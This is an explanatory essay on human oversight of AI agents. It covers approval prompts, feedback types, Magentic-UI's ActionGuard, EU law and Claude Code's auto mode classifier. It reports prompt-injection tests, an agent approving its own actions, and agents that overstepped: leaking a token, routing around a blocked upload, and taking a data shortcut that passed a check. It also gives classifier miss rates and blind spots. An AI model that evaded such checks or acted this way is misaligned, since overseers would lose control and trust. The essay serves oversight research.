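# Supervising and correcting autonomous AI agents: human oversight and specific feedback

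## What it means to supervise and correct an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, carries it out with a tool, reads the result, and continues until it judges the task done. Each action is one use of a tool, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a message. The software developer Simon Willison defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A chatbot that only answers questions is not an agent under either definition, nor is a program that completes a programmer's half-typed line.

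Supervising an agent means deciding what it may do, following its work closely enough to notice mistakes, and judging the results. Correcting it means giving feedback that changes what it does next. Both are hard mainly because one request can set off dozens or even hundreds of actions, and the person who made it has time to look at only a few of them.

In an invented example, a researcher gives an agent a survey file with 1,000 respondents and asks it to clean the file and report the mean income. The agent deletes every row with a missing answer to any question, which leaves 640 rows, and reports a mean of $42,000 without mentioning the deletions. Of the 360 people removed, 120 had given no income figure and could not have been included in the mean anyway. The other 240 had given their income but skipped another question, such as one about pensions that people on low pay tended to leave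 blank. Their mean income is $31,000. Including them lowers the overall mean to $39,000, now calculated from 880 people.

The agent's commands all ran without error, and the average is accurate, but it describes the wrong group, people who fill in every box. Even $39,000 is open to argument, because 120 incomes remain unknown. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) mention this kind of choice in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, since dropping incomplete records can change the population that an analysis represents. They add that such a choice may be reasonable and still deserve the user's judgment. The deletion is a consequential decision, which is a choice the agent makes on its own that changes what the result means, whom it affects or whether anyone can undo it.

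### How the loop runs

A language model by itself only produces text. A surrounding program, which developers call the harness, does everything else. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working folder and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies either with a message for the user or with a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt again. The cycle stops when the model replies with a message and no tool request.

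The survey task might take three passes:

1. The goal arrives. The model writes a short plan (look at the file, clean it, compute the mean) and asks for the first five rows. The harness prints them, and two have gaps.
2. The model writes a script that removes incomplete rows and prints the mean of the income column. The harness runs it. The result is a single number.
3. The model has what it needs, so it requests no further tool and writes its answer.

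Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a similar example in its developer documentation. Asked to fix failing tests, the agent runs the tests, reads the relevant files, edits one, runs the tests again, and then reports. Larger jobs repeat the same cycle many more times. The plan from step 1 is earlier text that the model can consult, but the loop by itself does not make later actions follow it.

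### What the model can read, and how a correction reaches it

The context is all the text the model can read when it produces its next step. It includes the instructions, the tool descriptions, the conversation so far, and each tool request with its output. Anything else the model knows comes from its weights, the numbers that training adjusted before the conversation began. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* states that everything Claude knows about the world comes from either training or the current context.

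In the survey case, the model read only five rows of the survey and one number. The script did not print a row count, so the figure 360 was not in the context, and the model would have needed another action to find it. The script's text was in the context, so the model could have told the researcher that it removed incomplete rows. But she never wrote down that she wanted a figure for everyone who took part, so the model could not have read that.

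The context also has a maximum size. Anthropic says its current flagship models can hold up to a million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. Conversation alone seldom fills that, but large files and long command outputs can. Near the limit, the harness uses compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the context with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in a conversation may be lost this way. If the researcher had begun by writing "keep everyone who gave an income", and the agent had then spent hours on other tables, her instruction might no longer be in the context when the agent reached the mean.

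A person checks an agent's work by reading the trace, the record of the agent's stated reasoning, actions and results. The trace can differ from the model's context. According to a version of Anthropic's *Context windows* from the period of the Claude 4.6 models, the service removes the model's reasoning from earlier turns before the model reads the conversation again. Bolin writes that Codex sends earlier reasoning back in encrypted form, with a readable summary. So a user may be reading a justification that is no longer in the model's context, or a summary of reasoning that is there in full.

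All this limits how a correction can work. A correction here means specific feedback on something the agent has done or is about to do, meant to change its behaviour. Such feedback can reach the agent in three ways.

Users ordinarily correct an agent through its context. The user types a message, the harness adds it to the prompt, and the agent takes it into account in its next step. This also works in the middle of a task. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user can press a key to cancel the running action, or type a correction without stopping the work. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the model reads such a correction as soon as the current tool calls finish.

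An agent starts each new session with a fresh context, so a correction from an earlier session has no effect unless someone saved it in a file or memory that the harness loads into later tasks. A saved correction is still text in the context, which Anthropic distinguishes from configuration that the software enforces.

The remaining way is to change the weights, and an individual user has very little say in that. Cursor trains its coding model Composer partly on how people respond to it. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that they collect billions of tokens of interactions, distil them into reward signals, compute new weights and test the new version before release, in a cycle of about five hours. A complaint about missing survey answers would be a tiny part of one of those batches. It might change the model slightly, but it would not teach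 the model the rule that the researcher had in mind.

### Four points at which a person can act

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), an interview study with software developers, sorts oversight by when it happens. People set limits beforehand, agree on a plan with the agent, watch it as it works and step in, or review what it produced.

Setting limits covers both written instructions and software settings. A written instruction has to be in the model's context to work, and other text there may override it. A setting that forbids a tool makes the harness block the action whatever the model chooses. In the survey case, the researcher could make the original file read-only. That would protect her data but would not help her check the mean, because the script can still drop rows from a working copy. A written instruction to report every exclusion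 with a count would expose the dropped rows, provided she thought to include it. Dhanorkar and colleagues observe that the limits developers set depend on failures they have met before or can imagine.

Agreeing on a plan means settling the main choices before the agent carries them out. Developers draft plans with the agent, split large tasks into small ones, and sometimes write the key piece of code themselves to show what they want. How much a plan reveals depends on its wording. If the researcher reads "Clean the data, then compute the mean", she can't tell what the agent will do with missing answers. She could tell from "Remove all rows with missing values", but she still would not know that this removes 360 people from her data unless the agent had counted them first. She could also ask the agent how it intends to treat missing answers.

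A person can follow the agent's actions as it works and interrupt it. The most structured way to do this is the permission prompt, which asks the user to approve or refuse one action before it runs. Here the prompt would show the cleaning script, and anyone who reads code could see the decision, though in Python's pandas library it could be a single short command, `dropna()`, among a dozen ordinary lines. Instead of asking the user, some products use an action classifier, an automated reviewer that allows or blocks each action. A classifier built to detect dangerous actions would probably not stop this script, which reads a local file and does arithmetic.

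When a person reviews the work after the run, what they find depends on what they open. The agent's final message reports a mean of $42,000 and doesn't mention a problem. The script shows that rows were deleted, but not how many. The reviewer can find the number by comparing row counts before and after, and can see why the deletion matters by comparing the incomes of the people kept with those of the people dropped. The mistake is easy to fix at this stage if the figure has stayed on the researcher's machine. Claude Code, for instance, saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a user can restore the earlier version, but Anthropic notes that this cannot reverse actions on remote systems such as databases. If the agent had already entered the mean in a shared database, the researcher would find the error in a late review but still have to clean up its effects.

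### Kinds of feedback

After noticing the error, the researcher still has to give the agent feedback, and her options differ in how much they leave the agent to guess.

A verdict is feedback that indicates only whether an attempt passed or failed. *Seq@K* (2026), a paper on testing models over several attempts, calls this binary feedback, from which the agent learns that it failed but not which requirements it missed. Refusing a permission prompt without giving a reason is close to a verdict. The harness returns the refusal to the model in place of a result, and the model typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

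Specific feedback names what is wrong, the requirement it breaks and, where possible, what to do instead. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) separates feedback that only points out the problem from feedback that also explains the fix. It also classifies what users write to chatbots unprompted. Some users repeat or rephrase the request, some ask for clarification, and some point out an error, with or without correcting it. A user who only rephrases a request may be objecting to the answer without saying so.

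A user can also edit the output directly instead of explaining what is wrong. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) treats such edits as a natural form of feedback in coding and writing assistants, since people make them anyway. The edit contains the right answer but usually not the reason for it. Like any other correction, it also has to enter the model's context. Claude Code, for example, adds a note when a file the model read earlier has changed on disk.

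Finally, the user can choose between alternatives that the agent offers. Companies have long collected such choices from paid annotators to train models, and a user can also make them during a task. Choosing takes little effort, but it limits the user to the options the agent offered.

| Feedback | In the survey case | What the agent must still work out |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "That figure is wrong." | Which step failed and what a right answer would be |
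| Specific, problem only | "You dropped people who gave an income but skipped another question." | How to treat missing answers instead |
| Specific, with the fix | "Average over everyone who gave an income, and say how many that is." | Whether the same rule holds for other tables |
| Direct edit | She changes the script so that it removes only rows with no income. | Why she did it and where else it applies |
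| Choice between alternatives | She picks $39,000 over 880 people, not $42,000 over 640. | Her reason, and whether she would prefer an option nobody offered |

Feedback can be more or less specific. *Benchmarking Code Improvement with Progressive, Adaptive, and Interactive Feedback* (Le, Yadavally et al., 2026) presents a six-level scale for hints about faulty code, which applies fairly well to the survey example. The first level gives only a symptom, here that the mean looks too high. The second identifies the inputs that cause the trouble, which are respondents who skipped a question. The third says what the program fails to keep track of (how many people it removed), and the fourth says where the fault lies (the cleaning step). The fifth supplies the missing idea, that a blank pension answer does not make an income answer unusable. The sixth gives the direction of the repair, which is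 to filter on the income column alone. The person giving feedback needs to know more at each level. The researcher can sense from general knowledge that $42,000 is too high, but she can hardly give the fifth-level hint without finding out what the script did.

### Three views and four questions

People who build and study agents disagree about where a supervisor should direct their limited attention. Some think a person should approve consequential actions before they run, because some of them cannot be undone. Others would have automated checks watch the actions, leaving the person free to interrupt when something looks wrong. A third group would have the supervisor focus on plans, decisions and alternatives, since a harmless action like running the cleaning script can involve a choice that changes the result. Claude Code has a mode resembling each approach. In manual mode, the agent asks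 before editing files or running shell commands. In auto mode, a classifier checks most actions, and in plan mode, the agent proposes a plan without editing the source files.

Four questions divide these views:

- **Do people catch an agent's mistakes when they look?** Approval before each action protects little if the researcher reads past `dropna()`, and a review of decisions fails in the same way if she nods at "clean the data".
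- **Does specific feedback do more than another attempt?** If a bare "wrong, try again" gets the agent to $39,000 just as often, then refusing an action or stopping a run is correction enough, and working out what went wrong is wasted effort.
- **Does a correction last?** A person can step back from single actions more safely if the agent still applies the rule about missing answers an hour later, or in next month's survey.
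- **Who should notice that guidance is needed?** The agent could have stopped to ask about the incomplete rows, which would have spared the researcher the search, but only if it recognised that there was a decision to ask about.

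## The case for human approval before consequential actions

When consequential actions require approval, the agent has to stop before it sends an email, pays an invoice or deletes a folder, and somebody has to agree. This is less work for the user than it may seem, because she does not have to watch the agent work.

The main argument for requiring human approval before an action is that a review afterward can come too late. If a survey agent writes a wrong mean into a shared database and a colleague copies it into a funding application that evening, a review the next morning happens after the error has already spread.

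As a rough rule, asking first is worthwhile when *p* × *q* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the probability that an action is wrong, *q* is the chance that a person notices the mistake when asked, *L* is the extra cost of finding it only afterwards, and *c* is the cost of one interruption. Suppose that one action in 200 is wrong, that the researcher would catch half of the wrong ones, and that an interruption costs a dollar of her time. If a late discovery costs $10,000, each prompt saves $25 on average. If it costs $20, each prompt saves only five cents, and she would do better to let the agent carry on and check later.

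Testing can lower *p*, but probably not to zero. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every possible sequence of actions in advance.

The user also knows things that the agent cannot look up. In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) watched people use an agent to price a family's visits to the Seattle Aquarium. The agent assumed that one participant lived outside Washington state. A local would spot this mistake immediately, but the agent could not find it by reasoning about the aquarium's website. Which actions are serious also varies between websites. *Building the Web for Agents* (2025) observes that an online bank and a static news article call for different approvals. It proposes that website operators help set them, because agent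 companies can only guess at such requirements from outside.

Somebody also has to answer for the result. Nobody can sue or dismiss an agent, but a person is a natural candidate if they agreed to a payment knowing what it was for. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, includes an argument that overseers are effective only if they have enough power over the system, enough access to the relevant facts, and fitting intentions. A user who clicks "approve" without any means of judging the action has, at most, the power. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, warn that such users become "moral crumple zones", researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term for people who absorb the blame for failures that others shaped.

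### How an approval step works

Magentic-UI is an open-source research prototype from Microsoft in which a lead agent directs several others that browse the web, write code and handle files. Before any of them acts, a component called ActionGuard checks the proposed action. The developers have already labeled each type of action as always, never or possibly irreversible. The software asks the user before uploading a file, which is always irreversible, but scrolls a page without asking because scrolling never is. Clicking a button may be irreversible, since the click could open a menu or buy a plane ticket.

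For that middle group, the software sends the proposed action and the recent history to a separate language model, which acts as a judge. The judge's instructions contain four questions:

- Could the action have real consequences for the user's safety or security?
- Could it cause changes that are irreversible or complicated to undo?
- Does it affect the integrity of data, privacy or the state of the system?
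- Could it affect other users or outside parties?

The judge should require approval if any answer is yes or if it is unsure. The instructions list submitting a form, sending an email and making a purchase as examples of actions that need a person's approval, and an ordinary web search as one that does not.

These questions sort actions mostly by how reversible they are and how far their effects spread beyond the user's own machine. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the same two criteria and adds cost, novelty (whether the agent has done this before in the same setting) and the agent's confidence that it has understood the request.

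In the survey case, ActionGuard would almost certainly stop the agent before it wrote to a shared database. It is less clear whether it would stop the agent before it ran the cleaning script, because the judge's instructions list harmless code as needing no approval but also include a question about data integrity. A prompt before the database write would come at the right moment, but it would show the researcher a request to save the number 42,000 without telling her what was wrong.

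Mozannar and colleagues tested the system against 24 attacks, including requests for private keys, fake browser updates and web pages with planted instructions. None worked in the default configuration. When they switched the protections off, planted instructions got the agent to leak private keys and to create a new access key on GitHub. In one case the agent logged into its own interface and approved its own actions, which is a good reason to keep approval controls out of the agent's reach.

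The test shows that the protections together make a difference, but not how much of that difference comes from approval. The default configuration also confines the agents to isolated containers and gives them a browser without the user's passwords. In one scenario, the agent asked permission to read a private key, but it would have failed even with approval because the key was not in its container.

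The same team watched 12 people use the system for an hour each. Participants wanted to approve payments, emails and subscriptions. Six saw no need for a prompt when the agent put something in a shopping cart, though two others preferred more prompts than strictly necessary. Four asked for a third option besides yes and no, to change the plan at that point.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's summary of *Article 14*, oversight measures should be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The people overseeing the system must be able to monitor, interpret and override it, and must be aware that they may rely on it too much.

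This falls short of a duty to approve each consequential action. In a talk that Langer and colleagues summarise, Anne Lauber-Rönsberg of TU Dresden explains that the overseer must be able to intervene, for instance by stopping the system or overriding its output. The provider decides which measures are appropriate. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. People who use a system privately need not oversee it. The rule closest to an approval step applies to remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must verify critical decisions, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

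None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which, according to the National Law Review, include AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, came into force six days before that date and postponed the duties to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, they now take effect on 2 August 2028.

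An agent that ranks job applicants would probably fall in the first group, but the researcher's agent probably would not unless someone used its results for one of the listed purposes. Lauber-Rönsberg leaves open how to implement human oversight for more autonomous agents. Mitchell and colleagues make the related complaint that governance frameworks in general describe what an overseer must be able to do but barely address whether a person can realistically do it at each decision.

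### When people stop reading

The main objection to requiring approval is that people say yes without reading. In the calculation above, the prompt saved $25 when the researcher caught half of the wrong actions. If she catches only one in a hundred, it saves 50 cents, which is less than the cost of interrupting her.

Approval prompts also encourage users to approve actions without checking them, a habit called approval fatigue. If one action in 200 is wrong, a user who approves everything is right 99.5% of the time and may not realize for weeks that she has stopped paying attention. Passi and Singh argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because users grow complacent and failures are harder to notice.

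Whatever the true detection rate, Mitchell and colleagues accept the objection and blame design. In their account, developers build agents to show their workings in the agent's terms and leave the user to interpret them. She has to pursue her own goal while supervising the agent, keep track of its plan, current state and earlier actions, and judge each new request as an expert would.

Passi and Singh cite a study in which researchers asked Magentic-One, the system that Magentic-UI grew out of, which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. Its five agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to reach an answer.

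The most far-reaching claim in Mitchell and colleagues' paper is that "oversight degrades the overseer". It extends what Lisanne Bainbridge, writing about automation in general in 1983, called an irony. The more an automated system can do, the less its human operator practises the work and the less she knows about the current situation. But she still has to step in when something unusual happens, which is when she most needs the skill and knowledge she has been losing. Each task a user hands to an agent is one fewer chance to learn what a reasonable result looks like. A researcher who has not cleaned a survey herself for two years may no longer think to ask about missing answers.

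Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop that Bainbridge's operators did not face. Companies train models on people's reactions. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, and the company counts their approval as success, training may favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which users would scrutinise even less. Cursor retrains its coding model on user interactions, which could create this loop, but the paper presents the loop as a possibility and doesn't show that it occurs.

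How strong is the evidence that overseeing agents wears people down? I would separate using AI from supervising it.

Much of the research the paper cites is about people using AI rather than supervising it, such as students who rely on chatbots or people who show reduced brain connectivity when they write essays with a language model. Its evidence on supervision comes from interviews with developers, including those by Dhanorkar and colleagues, and from self-reports, one of them an anonymous Reddit post. The paper describes no study that tests people's skills before and after months of approving an agent's actions. Bainbridge's argument makes a decline in those skills plausible, but its size is unknown.

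Mitchell and colleagues also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a plan that is still running. This difference is real, but it shows only that adapting will be harder.

### Remedies, and where they come from

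The paper's first remedy is deliberate friction, which makes the user think before she agrees. She might record her own view before seeing the agent's. If the researcher had first written "average over everyone who gave an income", a script that removed all incomplete rows would have contradicted her note. The software might prompt her at a risky moment to state what assumption her approval rests on. It might offer alternatives, such as 640 respondents or 880, instead of a single proposal to accept or refuse. Or it might let her decide when to see the agent's output, so that she can try the problem unaided.

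Other remedies save the user's attention for the decisions that need it. Developers can set bounds within which the agent needs no approval, and can present a finished unit of work as one set of changes so that the user judges related actions together. Interfaces should also help her regain her understanding of the situation when she returns to a task. The paper gives little detail on how to do this, but Passi and Singh suggest that a user could click on part of a result to see the steps and reasoning that produced it.

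The remaining remedies fall mostly to employers:

- **Training** teaches overseers which errors to expect, how to tell fluent output from correct output, and how to notice their own attention slipping.
- **Upkeep of skill** means regularly doing the underlying task without AI.
- **Rotation** moves people between tasks, or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. Breaks and shifts serve a similar purpose.
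- **Monitoring** looks for signs of fatigue, such as review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. Employers can also plant known errors and see whether the reviewer catches them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that managers could turn the data to other uses.
- **Role design** keeps the job of approving away from anyone who gains from a yes, and removes output targets that punish careful review.

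Few of these measures are supported by evidence from people supervising agents. Mitchell and colleagues ran no tests. They say the idea of a user who prevents unintended harm comes from aviation, and they support rotation with a 1996 study of people monitoring automated systems. The prompts that probe a user's reasoning come from work on AI-assisted search, and tracking how acceptance changes with fatigue comes from work on alerts in clinical software. Two of the monitoring measures are new proposals. Approval gates are the exception. Magentic-UI tried one on a working agent, but with 12 users, and it didn't measure how often they caught a bad action.

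Friction raises the chance that the user notices a mistake, but it also makes every interruption longer, so it suits a handful of serious actions and would be unbearable on hundreds. Mitchell and colleagues concede that people may dislike systems that reduce their overreliance. The organisational remedies are unavailable to a researcher working alone, who has nobody to rotate with and can't separate the role of overseer from that of the person who wants the result.

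### Mistakes that no prompt would have stopped

Passi and Singh spent time in a computational biology laboratory where a team was testing how well agents, including Claude Code and Codex, do ordinary research tasks. The team ran the agents, then examined their outputs and records.

One task used video of fruit flies exposed to a small light that switched on and off. The agent had to compare the flies' speed in the two conditions by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the group. Instead, it used one fly's data to represent all of them. By luck, that fly moved at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed. The team discovered the shortcut only by reviewing how the agent had reached its answer.

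The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described another kind of error in a task that involved determining when a fly's leg is on the ground. The programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB starts from one. An agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The code still runs without errors, and the graph looks plausible.

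These cases are a problem for approval rules based on reversibility. Reading a data file, taking an average and saving a result are all easy to undo, so a guard that checks for irreversible actions would be unlikely to stop them. Mistakes in steps like these are also the ones that matter most in the survey case. Passi and Singh argue that builders favour ways to intervene in an agent's work over ways to understand it, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent did.

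The scientists could have prevented the shortcut with the fly by spelling out the method beforehand, but the team argued about how detailed the instructions should be. In one small experiment, detailed prompts cost more to run, but the agent did slightly worse with sparse ones. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a detailed prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test. Outside a test, giving the agent the solution would be fine, but the scientist would have to know in advance which steps the agent might skip.

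The cases come from one laboratory and show what can go wrong, but not how often. The work is also not independent support for Mitchell and colleagues, because Samir Passi is an author of both and of the interview study with Dhanorkar. The fly case is still hard to dismiss, because the agent's answer was correct and a scientist checking only the number would have had no reason to reject it.

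## The case for automated checks and a person who can interrupt

If users stop reading permission prompts, an action classifier can check the agent's actions in their place, leaving users free to step in when the work goes wrong.

Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This alone doesn't show that they review carelessly, since a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if only one action in 200 were wrong. Their settings are better evidence that many no longer want to review each action. By June 2026, 62% of users had either tried the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. For these users, the alternative to an automated check is often no check.

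An automated check also costs much less than a prompt, because it takes a short delay and a little computing instead of a dollar of the researcher's time. In the $20 case, where a prompt saved only five cents, a classifier that caught four in five wrong actions would save eight cents, which could well cover its cost. It can check hundreds of small risks that would never be worth a prompt, and can do so without fatigue. The weak point is the detection rate, because a classifier that looks for dangerous commands may catch almost none of the mistakes that matter in a survey.

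### How auto mode checks an action

Claude Code's auto mode uses this arrangement. It began in March 2026 as an option on Anthropic's Team plan that an administrator had to approve, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026). On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. On 28 September, Anthropic extended the default to interactive sessions in the terminal and the code editor VS Code, on every plan and cloud provider. In late October, it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team. Users who have set a different default can keep it. Manual mode is still the default for organisations on Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, and for unattended scripted runs.

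Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) gives four reasons an agent might do something dangerous. The agent may take more initiative than the user wanted, misjudge what an action will affect, follow instructions that an attacker planted in a file or web page (prompt injection), or pursue a goal of its own. The engineers tuned the classifier mainly to catch excessive initiative and misjudgment, because they had real examples of both from inside the company. In one, the agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster.

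An action goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule brings up a permission prompt, and a narrow allow rule, such as one for running the tests, lets it through. Auto mode suspends very broad allow rules, for instance one that permits any Python command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.
2. Reading files and editing those in the working folder need no review. Exceptions include changes to protected files, such as the agent's own settings, and the first attempt to read something outside the folder.
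3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and messages to other agents.
4. If the classifier allows the action, it runs. Otherwise the agent receives a refusal with the reason.

The classifier is itself a language model. Anthropic's *Permission modes* documentation lists what Claude Code sends it: the user's messages, the agent's tool requests other than simple lookups, and the project's standing instructions. Claude Code leaves out the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue that the user had implicitly agreed. It also leaves out the output of tools, which could contain an attacker's instructions. A separate probe scans that output before the agent reads it and adds a warning to anything suspicious.

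If the agent tries to delete "job abc123", the classifier can't distinguish a name found in a search from one the agent made up, because it doesn't see the agent's messages or the tool output. When the engineers added those inputs, the classifier did worse on cases of excessive initiative. When they gave it only tool requests, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

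The review has two stages. A fast filter answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model considers the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. Anthropic published these results for the version it launched in March:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
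|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes auto mode bearable to use, but it lets more dangerous actions through. About nine of the 52 overeager actions got past both stages, and with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the history of a shared branch.

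The researcher's cleaning script would almost certainly pass both stages. The classifier would be more likely to block the script if it overwrote the original survey file, because the default rules forbid irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session.

### Blocks and what follows them

The default rules cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, relying on code or credentials that the agent has no reason to trust, and interfering with other people's work. At first the classifier trusts only the working folder and the online repositories already connected to it, so it may block an upload to the company's own cloud storage until somebody lists that storage as trusted.

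The user can lift many blocks by saying exactly what she wants. "Clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites the history of a branch, but "force-push this branch" does. Other blocks, which Anthropic calls hard denies, stay in place whatever she says. By default, they cover sending code or secrets to an outside destination. To do that, she has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

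She can also forbid things in conversation. If she writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until she lifts the ban in a later message. But the classifier looks for the ban in the conversation at each check, so the ban can be lost if compaction removes the message containing it. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that must never happen.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code tells the agent to find a safer way and not to work around the block, so a mistaken block usually means one retry. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked this, and the user was asked what to do next. In another, an engineer asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account. Anthropic chose these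 examples, but a tired user might well approve actions like these.

After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. This safeguard has become weaker for runs with nobody present. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached either limit. According to the current documentation, the agent now keeps working without running the blocked action.

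### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives figures on how people interrupt agents. Anthropic published the study in February, before auto mode was available, so the sessions with full auto-approval ran without auto mode's classifier.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common with experience, rising from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question, or the user stops it.

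People who give the agent more freedom also interrupt it more often. A user who approves each action can refuse a bad one, so she rarely needs to interrupt. Once she turns off the approval prompts, she has to interrupt the agent to stop it in the middle of a task. Anthropic interprets this pattern as a change of strategy, in which experienced users let the agent work and step in when it needs redirecting.

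The figures fit that interpretation but don't establish it. Suppose that in 100 turns, a new user interrupts five and refuses a prompt in ten others, while an experienced user interrupts nine and sees no prompts. The experienced user interrupts nearly twice as often but objects in nine turns rather than 15. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The experienced users were also unusually heavy users. The study of experience covered only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time it came out had averaged around five a day or more.

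Many interruptions had little to do with preventing harm. Anthropic used Claude to sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction; in 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much; and in 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting.

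On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Of the stops that Claude classified, 35% were to offer the user a choice between approaches and 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Anthropic warns that Claude Code may be asking unnecessary questions or stopping at the wrong moments.

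To interrupt an agent, someone also has to be watching it. That is realistic for a typical turn, which lasts about 45 seconds. But the longest turns, roughly one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Nuro, a self-driving company that Anthropic names as a customer, uses auto mode for research agents that work overnight. Its engineers are asleep then and can't interrupt the agents, though they can review the results in the morning.

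Human involvement also seems to fall as tasks get harder. Anthropic estimated that people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks its developer customers ran, but only 67% on complex ones. Approving every step becomes less practical as the steps multiply. Anthropic cautions that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and compare the output before releasing it. In the fruit fly case, the output looked right, so a scientist had to study the method to find the mistake.

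### Does auto mode reduce harm?

Anthropic's main evidence from real use comes from sessions in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a database that a live service depends on. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level the company tested.

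These results call for caution because a model did the grading, and Anthropic doesn't report how often human graders agreed with it. Random grading mistakes would tend to make a difference between the modes harder to see, but a bias could create a false one, for instance if the grader overrated the safety of sessions with many classifier refusals.

Users also chose their own mode, and those who turned on auto mode may have had different tasks, more experience or better-protected systems. These differences could have biased the comparison in either direction.

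Both percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show which mode leads to more serious harm overall. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 auto mode sessions, the published rates would give 63 seriously harmful sessions under manual approval and 72 under auto mode, making auto mode look worse overall. Nothing suggests that the flagging was this uneven, but Anthropic doesn't publish the numbers that would rule it out.

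The company also sells the product and benefits when agents run longer without stopping. I take the result as modest evidence that auto mode is safer than manual approval as most people practise it. It doesn't establish how auto mode compares with a person who reads every prompt. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers avoids the problem of users choosing their own mode, but it measured whether people noticed a planted command, not how much harm occurs in real work.

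Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier for Anthropic more directly. In a two-week pilot, its researchers inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work and gave Anthropic a set that the classifier had missed. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo then tested it on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The updated classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. Across all these attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

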